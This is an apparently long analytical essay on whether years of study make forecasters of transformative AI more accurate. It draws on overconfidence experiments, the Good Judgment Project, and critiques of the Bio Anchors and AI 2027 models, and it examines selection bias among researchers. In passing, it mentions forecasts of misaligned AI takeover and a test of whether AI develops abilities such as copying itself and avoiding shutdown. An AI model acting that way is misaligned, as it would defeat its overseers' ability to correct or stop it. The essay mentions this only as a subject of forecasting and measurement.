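Experience might still do harm if it makes people more confident without making them more accurate. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, the case history of a real man in four parts. After each part they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and estimated how many they had got right. Each question had five options, so guessing would get about 20% right.

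Between the first instalment and the last, the readers' accuracy went from 26% to 28%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. They started out slightly overconfident and ended up expecting nearly twice as many correct answers as they got. The professional psychologists were no more accurate than the students.

Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie ran a similar test in 2008 with knowledgeable football fans. The fans predicted the results of college games from statistics about two unnamed teams. They received six statistics at a time, up to thirty, and revised their predictions after each batch. Going from six statistics to thirty raised accuracy by about two percentage points and confidence by about ten.

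The extra information may still have been useful. Extra searching helped Bridgewater's AI forecaster enormously, because it could look for the particular facts it was missing. But Tsai and her colleagues think people can make good use of only so much information, and that they don't allow for that limit when they judge how sure to be. These experiments suggest that people can't tell when more information has stopped helping. After a thousand hours of reading about TAI, someone may keep growing surer of a date simply because each new article fits the story they already have.

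Confidence is still some guide to accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found that the more confident ones tended to be more accurate. The link was small, so it would be unwise to choose between two TAI forecasters by how confident they are.

### When experience teaches

Experience makes an enormous difference in some fields, such as chess. In 2009 Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist known for studying how firefighters make good decisions under pressure, tried to work out why they had such different opinions of experts. They agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the environment has stable patterns and the expert has had long practice, with quick, clear feedback, in which to learn them.

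James Shanteau had reached a similar view in 1992 by comparing professions. He listed weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges among the experts who perform well, and clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. The successful experts mostly dealt with physical things rather than human behaviour, faced similar problems repeatedly and found out when they were wrong.

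Ruscio (2006) uses Scrabble to show what good practice looks like. Tournament players have 25 minutes each per game and must decide quickly. After huge amounts of study and play, some produce near-perfect moves with little apparent effort. Players can check afterwards whether a better word was available, but a therapist can't find out what would have happened if she had given a patient a different diagnosis, and she may never see the patient again.

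The table applies the two conditions to several tasks, including two kinds of AI forecast.

| Task | Are there stable patterns? | What feedback does the expert get? |
|---|---|---|
| Playing chess | Yes, the rules never change | A win or loss within hours |
| Forecasting rain for tomorrow | Yes, similar conditions recur | A clear answer the next day |
| Diagnosing a psychological problem | Some, but patients vary | Often late, unclear or missing |
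| Forecasting borders in 25 years | Few | An answer after most of a career |
| Forecasting an AI test score for next December | Some, though progress can jump | A clear answer within a year |
| Forecasting the arrival of TAI | Unknown, as it has never happened | One answer, which people may dispute |

In ten years, a weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day gets about 3,650 results, while someone who makes twenty forecasts a year about AI gets 200. The AI forecaster also learns less than she would from 200 independent results, because one unexpectedly good model can raise a dozen test scores at once. If all twenty of her forecasts for a year were too low, they may all have been wrong for the same reason.

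### What a TAI forecaster can learn from

A forecast of TAI usually involves several steps, such as estimating how much companies will spend on computing power, how capable the resulting systems will be, how much customers will pay for them, and how long they will take to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters can check the first three estimates every year against company accounts, data centre construction, benchmark scores (results on standard tests of AI systems) and revenue, but they get no such feedback on the last.

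Long experience could make someone a good judge of how fast benchmark scores rise, but leave her untested on what a given score means for the economy. Two specialists could agree about every benchmark for the next five years and still predict dates for transformative AI that are twenty years apart. Revenue forecasts are a more relevant test than benchmark forecasts, because revenue shows that people find the systems useful. But an industry can earn a lot of money without transforming the world, so even a perfect record on revenue would leave much of a forecast about transformative AI untested.

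People also have to use the feedback that exists. Collins reports that many of Tetlock's experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. An expert who misremembers a forecast this way may see nothing to correct. Someone who has spent ten years reading and arguing about AI without writing down any numbers may have had hardly any useful practice, while someone who wrote down twenty forecasts a year and checked them has had some, even if both honestly report the same number of hours.

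### Whether generalists really beat specialists

None of this shows that outsiders with good forecasting records would do better. Many people believe they would because of a famous claim about the Good Judgment Project. *Book Review: Superforecasting* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives a typical version, in which teams of superforecasters did 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. If people without that access could beat professionals who had it, specialist knowledge of AI might not help much either.

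The consultancy Arb Research looked for the evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and found that the claim was a misunderstanding. The main source was a 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and his colleagues. US intelligence analysts had their own prediction market, where people trade on whether events will happen and the price serves as a probability. The study compared that market with several ways of combining the Good Judgment Project's forecasts on the same 139 questions, which ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014.

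The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market. It used forecasts from ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the combined forecast away from 50%. When the project's volunteers traded in their own market, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the famous gap therefore came from a better formula for combining forecasts rather than from better forecasters. Goldstein's team picked the best method after seeing the results, though several others were almost as good.

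Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, accept that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts. They add that a market of only superforecasters did as well as the winning formula the following year. This suggests that superforecasters might also have beaten the analysts' market, but the inference combines comparisons from different years.

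It is also unclear how often the analysts answered questions in their own fields. A reader of Arb's review pointed out that the analysts could choose their questions, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble. If so, even a fair win by generalists would be weak evidence of how they compare with specialists answering questions in their own fields.

Arb found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts. In the one it considered best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. This is too little evidence to justify dismissing experts.

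Forecasters need some knowledge of AI, just as Tetlock's undergraduates needed some knowledge of politics. Someone who has never heard of scaling laws, the regular relationships between the computing power used to train a system and how well it performs, is missing one of the few stable patterns in the field. For this reason, Arb thought expertise in machine learning could help forecasters a lot, but was only 40% confident of this. It suggested looking for competent machine-learning researchers who are keen on forecasting, then selecting those with the best results.

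## Whether more hours can correct a wrong model or a bias

Someone who spends another thousand hours studying transformative AI will probably give steadier forecasts, because they will depend less on what she happened to read that week. But they can still be wrong by decades. Whether the extra study makes them more accurate depends on which kind of error it removes.

### Bias and noise in one formula

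Suppose a forecast is the true value plus a constant bias, *b*, and random noise with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Its expected squared error is then *b*² + *s*².

It makes sense to measure errors in a forecast date using the logarithm of the number of years to go, so that saying 20 years when the truth is 10 is as large an error as saying 40 when the truth is 20. With natural logarithms, an error of 0.6 means being off by a factor of about 1.8.

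The table gives invented figures for two people. The last column shows the range within one standard deviation of each person's average forecast.

| Forecaster | Bias | Noise | Expected squared error | Typical forecasts if TAI is 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-time thinker | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 | 15 to 22 years |
| Newcomer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 | 7 to 18 years |

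The newcomer is more accurate on average, even though her answers vary widely. Even if more work removed all of the thinker's noise, her error would still be 0.36. The thinker does better than the newcomer only if her bias is below about 0.47 (the square root of 0.26 − 0.04), meaning her forecasts centre on a date within a factor of 1.6 of the truth. So more hours can make her more accurate than the newcomer only if they reduce her bias.

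Averaging more people's forecasts also reduces noise, and it takes less effort than long study. If four newcomers make independent errors, their average has an expected squared error of about 0.07. Averaging four thinkers who share the same bias only lowers the expected squared error from 0.40 to 0.37. If long study only reduced noise, a reader could get the same benefit by polling a few sensible newcomers.

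We can't fill in this table for real people, because separating someone's bias from their noise requires their forecasts of many events, and TAI is a single event. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) calls doing this for a single event "difficult, arguably impossible". But we can look at what reduced bias in forecasting tournaments, and at what went wrong in models of AI progress that took a great deal of work.

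### What improved the tournament forecasters

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used the Good Judgment Project's data to find out why training, teams and the selection of superforecasters had improved accuracy. Their BIN model splits accuracy into bias, information and noise. Information is a separate component because two people with no bias and no noise can still know different amounts.

They illustrate the three parts with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the chance of two heads. With no other knowledge, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Her answers vary with the outcome, so this variation is information. Another forecaster sees nothing but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, so he says 36%, which is bias. A third sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one.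 She also says 0% or 50%, but her answers are unrelated to the outcome, so their variation is noise.

The full model treats each event as the result of a sum of evidence, *T*, and the event happens if *T* is above zero. The forecaster acts on her own reading of the evidence, *F*. The three parts are then:

- bias = the average of *F* minus the average of *T*
- information = the covariance of *F* and *T*, meaning how closely they move together
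- noise = the variance of *F* minus that covariance.

The researchers fix the variance of *T* at 1, so information runs from 0 (knowing nothing) to 1 (knowing everything).

They applied this to yes-or-no questions open for no more than 180 days, using the forecasts that stood 30 days before the outcome. They worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. Bias therefore means consistently overestimating or underestimating the probability of change, and most groups overestimated it.

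The next table shows how much each improvement reduced the comparison group's Brier score, and how much of that reduction came from each part. The effect of changing one part depends on the other two, so Satopää and colleagues calculated each part's contribution for every possible order of changes and averaged the results.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
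| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training people who work in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters against ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Superforecasters against untrained people working alone | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise reduction accounts for more than 80% of the gain from training and about half of the gain from teams and from selecting superforecasters. The training result surprised the researchers, because they had designed the course to reduce biases such as neglecting base rates. The course seems to have made people more consistent. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias, with an estimated probability of at least 99% in both comparisons. Superforecasters had very little bias, but the estimated probability that they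 had less than the comparison groups was lower (73% and 90%).

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that effort alone will remove bias, but the researchers define bias narrowly. They count overconfidence as noise, because random errors push forecasts too close to 0% or 100%. An example is someone who says 95% when she should say 75%, and 5% when she should say 25%. Most people would call that a bias, and by that standard training reduced bias more than the table suggests.

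The definition fits the dispute about timelines fairly well, since someone who always expects change too soon has the kind of bias that Satopää and colleagues measured. Teams and training reduced bias more when the outcome was up to 60 days away than when it was close, so bias could matter even more for forecasts of distant events. But 60 days is very short compared with most TAI timelines.

Satopää and colleagues think teams reduced bias because the project had warned them about groupthink and told them to challenge one another. They also suggest that bias is harder to remove than noise because a forecaster can reduce noise just by avoiding extreme answers, but to correct a bias she may have to find similar events and work out how often they happened. That takes skill and effort, so more hours could help if she spends them on this. Finding similar events is much easier for arms embargoes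 than for TAI, which has few plausible precedents.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, examined ways of combining forecasts. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods reduced bias as well and drew more information out of the group.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's report on transformative AI, usually called Bio Anchors, is a good test of what long work can do because it was the best-known timelines forecast of the early 2020s and we now have several years of data on its inputs. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers for feedback, warned of possible errors and published the model so that people could change its numbers. The draft was more than 200 pages long with its appendices, according to the research group Epoch AI.

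The report reached a date in four steps:

1. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. She had no direct way to know, so she used several biological comparisons, or anchors. One was the computing power of a human brain. Another was all the computation in animal brains over the whole of evolution.
2. She estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce that requirement.
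3. She estimated how much computation the largest AI project could afford each year, given falling prices and rising budgets.
4. For each year, she worked out the chance that the affordable amount would exceed the required amount. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, and kept back 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

The median was around 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that much of the report held up. AI did improve mainly because companies used more computation. Cotra's forecasts of prices and of how much companies would be willing to spend were both close, even though few people in 2020 expected such a boom in data centres.

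Cotra's estimate that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year was far too low; Epoch later put the figure at about 200%. She also didn't account for companies training their systems for longer. The review compares the combined effect on "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra's numbers, and those in a later model by the researcher Tom Davidson, implied growth of 3.6 times a year, while Epoch's figures imply 10.7 times. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

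If growth is steady, the wait is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Suppose AI needs a trillion times more effective compute. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, this takes about 22 years, and if it grows 10.7 times a year, it takes less than 12. The slower rate makes the wait 1.85 times as long whatever the size of the gap. Two or three inputs therefore produced a bias of about 0.6 in log-years, the same as the long-time thinker's in the example above.

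Of her report's four main components, Cotra wrote, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." She relied mostly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months, equivalent to efficiency rising by nearly 70% a year. She then assumed slower improvement for TAI, because researchers can make progress more easily on a narrow test with a clear score. Even 70% would have been far too low, so this adjustment made her error worse. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already made the obvious improvements.

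The review suggests that Cotra could have spent fewer hours on anchors, since removing all but the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the forecast. Another month of reading about algorithms might not have helped much, because she knew of only two papers that had tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically. But she could have given her estimate of that progress a much wider range. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, later criticised the model for using single values for key inputs like this one, which made its forecast too confident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

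Davidson's 2023 model added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. According to the review, Cotra's method was sound, but one badly wrong input was nearly enough to ruin the result.

That conclusion may be a bit too generous. The review treats 2030 as a success because it matches what many people in the field now think, but they could be wrong. Cotra was also forecasting TAI, while the review discusses AGI, which might arrive years before its full effects on the world. Her date could still prove more accurate than 2030. The data show that her inputs were wrong, which is strong evidence of bias in the model, but we can't yet tell from them how wrong her date was.

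Another of Cotra's inputs may have had a deeper problem. She estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain. *Open Thread 422*, a later post on the same blog, relays an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra's estimate drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These have almost nothing to do with the state of AI, so they would have given a similar answer in 2000 or 2040. If so, this part of the model could not reflect progress in AI research. The blog's author found the objection interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it for more than five years.

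### The AI 2027 timelines model

The scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 with its own timelines model. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. This would be a step towards TAI. In June a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. They did the work in their spare time and said they were no expert on AI.

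Most of the argument concerned the simpler of the model's two methods, which extends a trend measured by the research group METR. METR times how long people take to do various tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds a given share of the time, called the AI's "time horizon". The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and calculated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder.

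titotal's main target was a "superexponential" curve, to which the authors had given a weight of 45%. Under ordinary exponential growth, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. In this version the first doubling took 4.5 months and each one after that took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is

45 × (1 − 0.9*ⁿ*) months.

The total time never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings it includes, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years from any starting point. The table shows how long the curve takes to reach tasks that require a month of human work (about 167 hours), before any of the model's other adjustments.

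| Time horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 seconds | 69 months | 36 months |

AI with a horizon of 15 seconds is far less capable than AI with a horizon of 15 minutes. Starting the forecast from the weaker AI delays the result by more than two years on the steady curve, but by only eight months on the accelerating curve. A forecast of AI progress that barely depends on how good AI is now should worry us, because its result then depends mostly on the shape of the curve. The 10% figure was set with little argument and no range of uncertainty.

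titotal also argued that almost nothing had tested the model. METR's trend had only eleven data points at the time, and many curves can pass close to eleven points. titotal drew six, each with a story to justify it. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI research had sped up since 2022 by far more than one of its own authors believed.

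The more complex method had a different problem. Its description included a curve fitted to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates instead of the curve's results. The forecasters said the curve had informed their estimates, but some of the estimates were quite different from what it implied.

*AI 2027*'s authors had offered to pay for criticism, and gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of the points. The odd result for past years came largely from a bug in the code. Fixing that alone pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. All the corrections, together with a few small improvements the authors added, moved one author's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by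 the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

Measured from the model's release, the wait nearly doubled, from 28 months to 55. This change of almost 0.7 in log-years is slightly larger than the effect of the wrong growth rate in Bio Anchors. It also went in the opposite direction, since correcting Cotra's inputs brought the date closer. These are only two cases, but they give no sign that working on a forecast for a long time always makes people expect AI too early or too late.

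The authors still defend the superexponential curve. They admitted that their original case for it was underdeveloped, but now think they should have given it more than 45%. They define a task's length by how long people take to do it, so AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. They also argue that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks, because long tasks have more in common with one another.

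The argument from infinity establishes only that, if AI will one day beat people at tasks of every length, growth in the time horizon must speed up at some point. That could happen when AI is already doing tasks that take people years, too late to affect the date of a superhuman coder. The argument also doesn't establish whether each doubling should take 10% or 2% less time than the last. The argument about shared skills is more relevant, but in 2025 there was little data on long tasks to test it with.

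titotal's broader complaint was that people should not base major life decisions on a model with so little support. The authors reply that they never asked anyone to trust it completely, and that people can't avoid making some assumption about timelines. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on what the job will be like in ten years, whether or not she gives a probability. The authors think intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. One of them, Eli Lifland, writes that his explicit models now seem far superior to his earlier, more intuitive forecasts. That might be true, but it is his own impression of his own work, and people tend to think well of methods they have spent a long time on.

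### When extra work reduces bias

Both cases support the worry that a forecaster can spend a long time building on a mistake. She may put most of her work into parts of a model that barely affect the answer, like the anchors Cotra averaged, while a rough guess elsewhere determines the date. She may also become more confident in the model as it grows, just as the readers in Oskamp's experiment became surer as the case history got longer. The *AI 2027* team argues that large errors are normal in this field, and cites another forecaster, Ted Sanders, whose median estimate of the computing cost of running TAI was at least a hundred million times the cost of running OpenAI's GPT-4. One member of the team thought this was far too high. The argument is a fair defence of the team's own mistakes, but it is also a good reason to put wide margins around the date from any such model, however much work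 went into it.

The work was still valuable, though, because it let other people find its mistakes. If Cotra had only said "around 2050, based on years of thought", nobody could have discovered that she was wrong about algorithms. Because she gave a number for algorithms, Crox could replace that number and see how the date changed. Davidson also built on her framework. If we count all of this as one effort, more hours did correct the bias, but other people put in many of the hours that mattered.

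Cotra also revised her forecast in 2022, moving her median to about 2040. She said this was largely because she had thought more and talked with people, rather than because of events. If short timelines prove right, further thought moved her in the right direction. But many people around her were moving the same way, so we can't tell how much of the change came from her own reasoning.

Outside criticism has the best evidence behind it. In the tournament, the one clear reduction in bias came from teams instructed to challenge each other, and criticism that cost $1,000 revealed problems that moved the *AI 2027* forecast by more than two years. Criticism works best when both sides can recognise the mistake. Nobody disputed the bug once titotal had found it, but after months of discussion the two sides still disagreed as much as ever about the shape of the curve, which is more important. Criticism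 can also miss things. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed early on that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested on one paper, but mentioned this almost as an aside while attacking her assumptions about hardware.

A forecaster can also build rival models and compare them, but this helps only if the models don't share the faulty part. Cotra's seemingly independent anchors all relied on the same evidence about algorithmic progress, so averaging them could not correct an error in that evidence. Both of *AI 2027*'s methods extended METR's trend. titotal's six curves were more useful because they made different assumptions about how progress works, and the spread between them showed how little the data constrained the forecast. *AI 2027*'s authors said they liked that part of titotal's critique.

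Checking a model against outcomes can be much quicker than either of these. *AI 2027* was published, its authors say, before they had tested how well its model reproduced the past. That test would probably have exposed the bug, though a curve can fit the past well and still go wrong next year. Forecasters can also publish the intermediate numbers their model predicts and compare them with what happens. Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress could be checked this way every year from 2020, long before anyone could score her date for TAI.

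## Who chooses to spend years on AI, and what that does to the average view

Some of the bias in a long-time thinker's forecast may predate her study of the subject. People who expect TAI soon have more reason to study it, because it would affect their own careers and families, while those who think it is a century away mostly work on other things. People who have spent thousands of hours on the subject could therefore expect TAI earlier than everyone else does, even if they learned nothing from studying it.

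### A worked example

Suppose that 200 people in a population of 1,000 lean towards early TAI before any of them has studied it. If 10% of them and 1% of the other 800 take up the subject, 20 people who lean early and 8 who don't will study TAI. In this group, 71% lean early, although studying TAI has changed nobody's view. Among the 972 who don't study it, 18.5% lean early, which is close to the original 20%.

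The 71% depends on how much more likely early-leaners are to take up the subject. The odds of leaning early were 1 to 4 in the whole population. If early-leaners are ten times as likely to take up the subject, the odds among the people studying it are 10 to 4, which gives the 71%. If they were only twice as likely, the odds would be 2 to 4, and 33% of the people studying it would lean early.

Selection can also continue after people start, because those who think TAI is distant may leave for more urgent work. If three-quarters of the early-leaners but only half of the others are still working on TAI five years later, 15 of the remaining 19 people (79%) lean early. A survey would then find that people with five years' experience expect TAI sooner than beginners do, and readers could easily but wrongly conclude that experience had changed their minds.

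The number of long-time thinkers who expect TAI soon is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them would have expected it without the years of thought. Those who leaned that way from the start may still be right, and if they had good reasons then, selection makes the group more accurate.

### How large the bias might be

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field, and that the greatest optimists are more likely to specialise in AGI, so AGI researchers have been selected for optimism twice. It assumes that people's timelines depend partly on what they know and partly on other things, such as their general optimism.

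To estimate the effect, AI Impacts used a collection of public predictions about human-level AI. The median AGI researcher expected it about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers in turn expected it several decades earlier than people outside the field, though those samples were small. AI Impacts treats these gaps as rough upper limits on selection bias. Part of each gap might instead come from wishful thinking or real expertise.

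That limit holds only if the other causes also make people expect AI sooner. Selection could account for more than the whole gap if knowing more about AI makes people expect it later, perhaps because they see how hard the problems are, but it might account for very little if knowledge makes them expect it sooner. AI Impacts accepts that expertise could work in either direction, so its figure is a guide to how large the selection bias could be and shouldn't be used to adjust anyone's forecast. A correction of "two decades" also makes little sense for someone who expects TAI in five years.

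The bias matters more because most published timelines come from the selected groups, so their average mostly reflects the views of people who chose to work on AI. Of the 41 statements since 2000 in AI Impacts' collection, 29 came from AI or AGI researchers, and about 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at the same groups.

AI Impacts thinks the problem applies to personal judgments but not to explicit procedures that other people can check. Published models only partly solve the problem, since Cotra still relied on her own judgment for several inputs.

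### Researchers who had thought more about AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The survey asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and how likely such machines were to have extremely good long-run effects, or extremely bad ones such as human extinction.

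| Thought given to the subject | Gave an extremely good outcome more than 10% | Gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10% |
|---|---|---|
| "Very little" or "a little" (621 people) | 68% | 34% |
| "A lot" or "a great deal" (1,113 people) | 41% | 71% |

These answers are about whether AI will turn out well, not when it will arrive, but they are hard to interpret for the same reason. Perhaps everyone started out like the people in the top row, and thinking more about AI led just over half of the unworried to become worried. Or perhaps nobody changed their mind, and 79% of the worried people chose to think a lot about the subject, compared with 44% of the unworried. Either explanation would produce these figures. Grace and colleagues say that more thought presumably improves predictions, but that people may also think a lot about AI because it worries them.

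The figures may be unreliable. Elsewhere in the paper, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome is 5%, both for people who had thought more and for those who had thought less. But if 71% of the first group gave it more than 10%, their median must also be above 10%. The medians for extremely good outcomes reverse the pattern in the table, at 15% for people who had thought more and 10% for the others. On a separate question about human extinction, the medians were 9% and 5%, respectively. Researchers who had thought more probably did give somewhat higher chances of disaster, but these figures don't reliably show that twice as many of them were worried.

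Working in AI for years is different from thinking about its future. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), reports that only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would outperform people at every task. Respondents who had worked in their field for at least twenty years were slightly less worried than respondents overall, with 48% giving an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. Those who had thought more about the issue were more worried.

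Time in the field had no significant effect on the dates people gave, though this comparison covered only about 200 people. But researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people 11 years sooner than those who took it elsewhere. That difference seems unlikely to reflect better knowledge of AI, so it supports AI Impacts' assumption that people's timelines depend on more than what they know.

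But the survey also contains a hint that the people who expected AI early knew something. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the year by which respondents as a whole gave a 50% chance of such machines moved from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT came out in between. If long-time thinkers expected AI early only because of the kind of people they were, the rest of the field would have no particular reason to move towards them when new evidence arrived. Publicity around ChatGPT, as well as the evidence, may have moved respondents. The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked, since people asked for a year put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

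### Forecasters who came to AI for other reasons

The cleanest test would be to pick people at random, have half of them study TAI for a few years, and then compare the two halves' views. Nobody has done this. The next best test is to look at people who became involved because they were good at forecasting and only then read the arguments.

Samotsvety recruited most of its members for their forecasting records, but some joined through social connections. Many members were already committed to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and in which worry about AI is common. When eleven members made forecasts about AI in 2022, the team also published separate figures for the five who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining.

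| Question | All eleven | The five |
|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes first | 81% | 86% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes first | 25% | 14% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% |

The two columns show similar timelines. The five thought AGI was slightly less likely within 20 years and slightly more likely by 2100. Their estimates of the danger were about 40% lower. So if effective altruism has biased Samotsvety's forecasts, it seems to have affected their estimates of danger much more than their timelines.

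This is a very small sample. Samotsvety discarded the highest and lowest answers to each question, so each figure for the five rests on only three forecasts. Several of the five had also become more involved in the movement since joining. Most of the team had read the same report on AI risk and discussed it together over several weeks. They may have agreed about dates because the evidence persuaded them, or because they had spent so much time talking to one another.

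Reading and discussion had far less effect on the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. Their median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried experts' median fell from 25% to 20%. The worried group accounted for nearly all the movement in percentage points, but both groups moved a little when measured in odds. The worried group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Many participants said their numbers had changed for reasons other than the arguments made during the project.

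If the worried experts held their views mainly because of what they had read, people who spent 80 hours on the same arguments should have moved towards those views. They hardly did, which is evidence that reading doesn't explain the experts' worry, or at least that two full-time weeks of it aren't enough. The organisers found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the disagreement either. However, one commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's opening point, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

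But the project chose people because they disagreed strongly, and they may be especially hard to persuade. Another commenter, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT, replied that the XPT had not picked its superforecasters for scepticism, and that hearing the arguments had not made them more worried either.

The two sides' remaining disagreement matters for timelines. They gave almost the same chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. TAI falls somewhere between these two milestones. A forecaster could accept everything a specialist says about the technology and still expect TAI much later than the specialist does,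 because she thinks the world will respond slowly.

The organisers also looked for questions whose answers would settle the argument by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points. The deeper disagreement seemed to be about starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from cases where the arrival of a more intelligent species had driven others extinct. People may well hold assumptions like these before they read anything about AI, and such assumptions would affect who finds the subject worth years of work.

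### Whether discussion brought people together

The XPT recorded how participants' forecasts changed as they argued. One question asked when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and an old Atari game. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports median answers of 2060 from superforecasters and 2046 from AI experts. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of individuals' median dates fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among the experts.

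If years of study had led the experts to the same well-supported answer, we might expect them to agree more than newcomers did, or at least not to disagree more after sharing their views. But only nine experts answered, and a standard deviation is sensitive to extreme values, so the whole increase could come from one person changing an already late date to one about fifteen years later.

The superforecasters' agreement is also less impressive than it sounds. The tournament's bonuses for predicting other people's forecasts gave them a reason to move towards the middle. Even without the bonuses, discussion may remove noise without correcting a shared bias.

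### Counting independent opinions

People who spend years thinking about AI also learn from one another, so a hundred of them may hold far fewer than a hundred independent opinions. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, the average of thirty forecasts is only about as reliable as the average of two independent ones.

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey of users of two forums where people often debate timelines, asking whose views they relied on most. The 91 respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all well-known writers on AI risk, came next. Clarke put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions, and suspected that some of the less popular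 names were also deferring to people in the main clusters.

Anyone could take the survey, so it may not represent even the forums' users. It may also understate how much people defer to others. One commenter pointed out that people like to think they have worked out their own view, and there is no clear line between examining an argument for yourself and trusting the person who made it.

One XPT team also gave weight to the views of Cotra and the futurist Ray Kurzweil because they "have spent a lot of time thinking and studying this topic". Another team pointed out that some of Kurzweil's earlier predictions had failed. According to Hadshar's summary, the teams cited Cotra's report, Karnofsky's forecasts and the Metaculus community as reasons to expect AI sooner. These sources overlap a good deal, because Karnofsky had used Cotra's report as one of his main inputs and many Metaculus users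 had probably read it.

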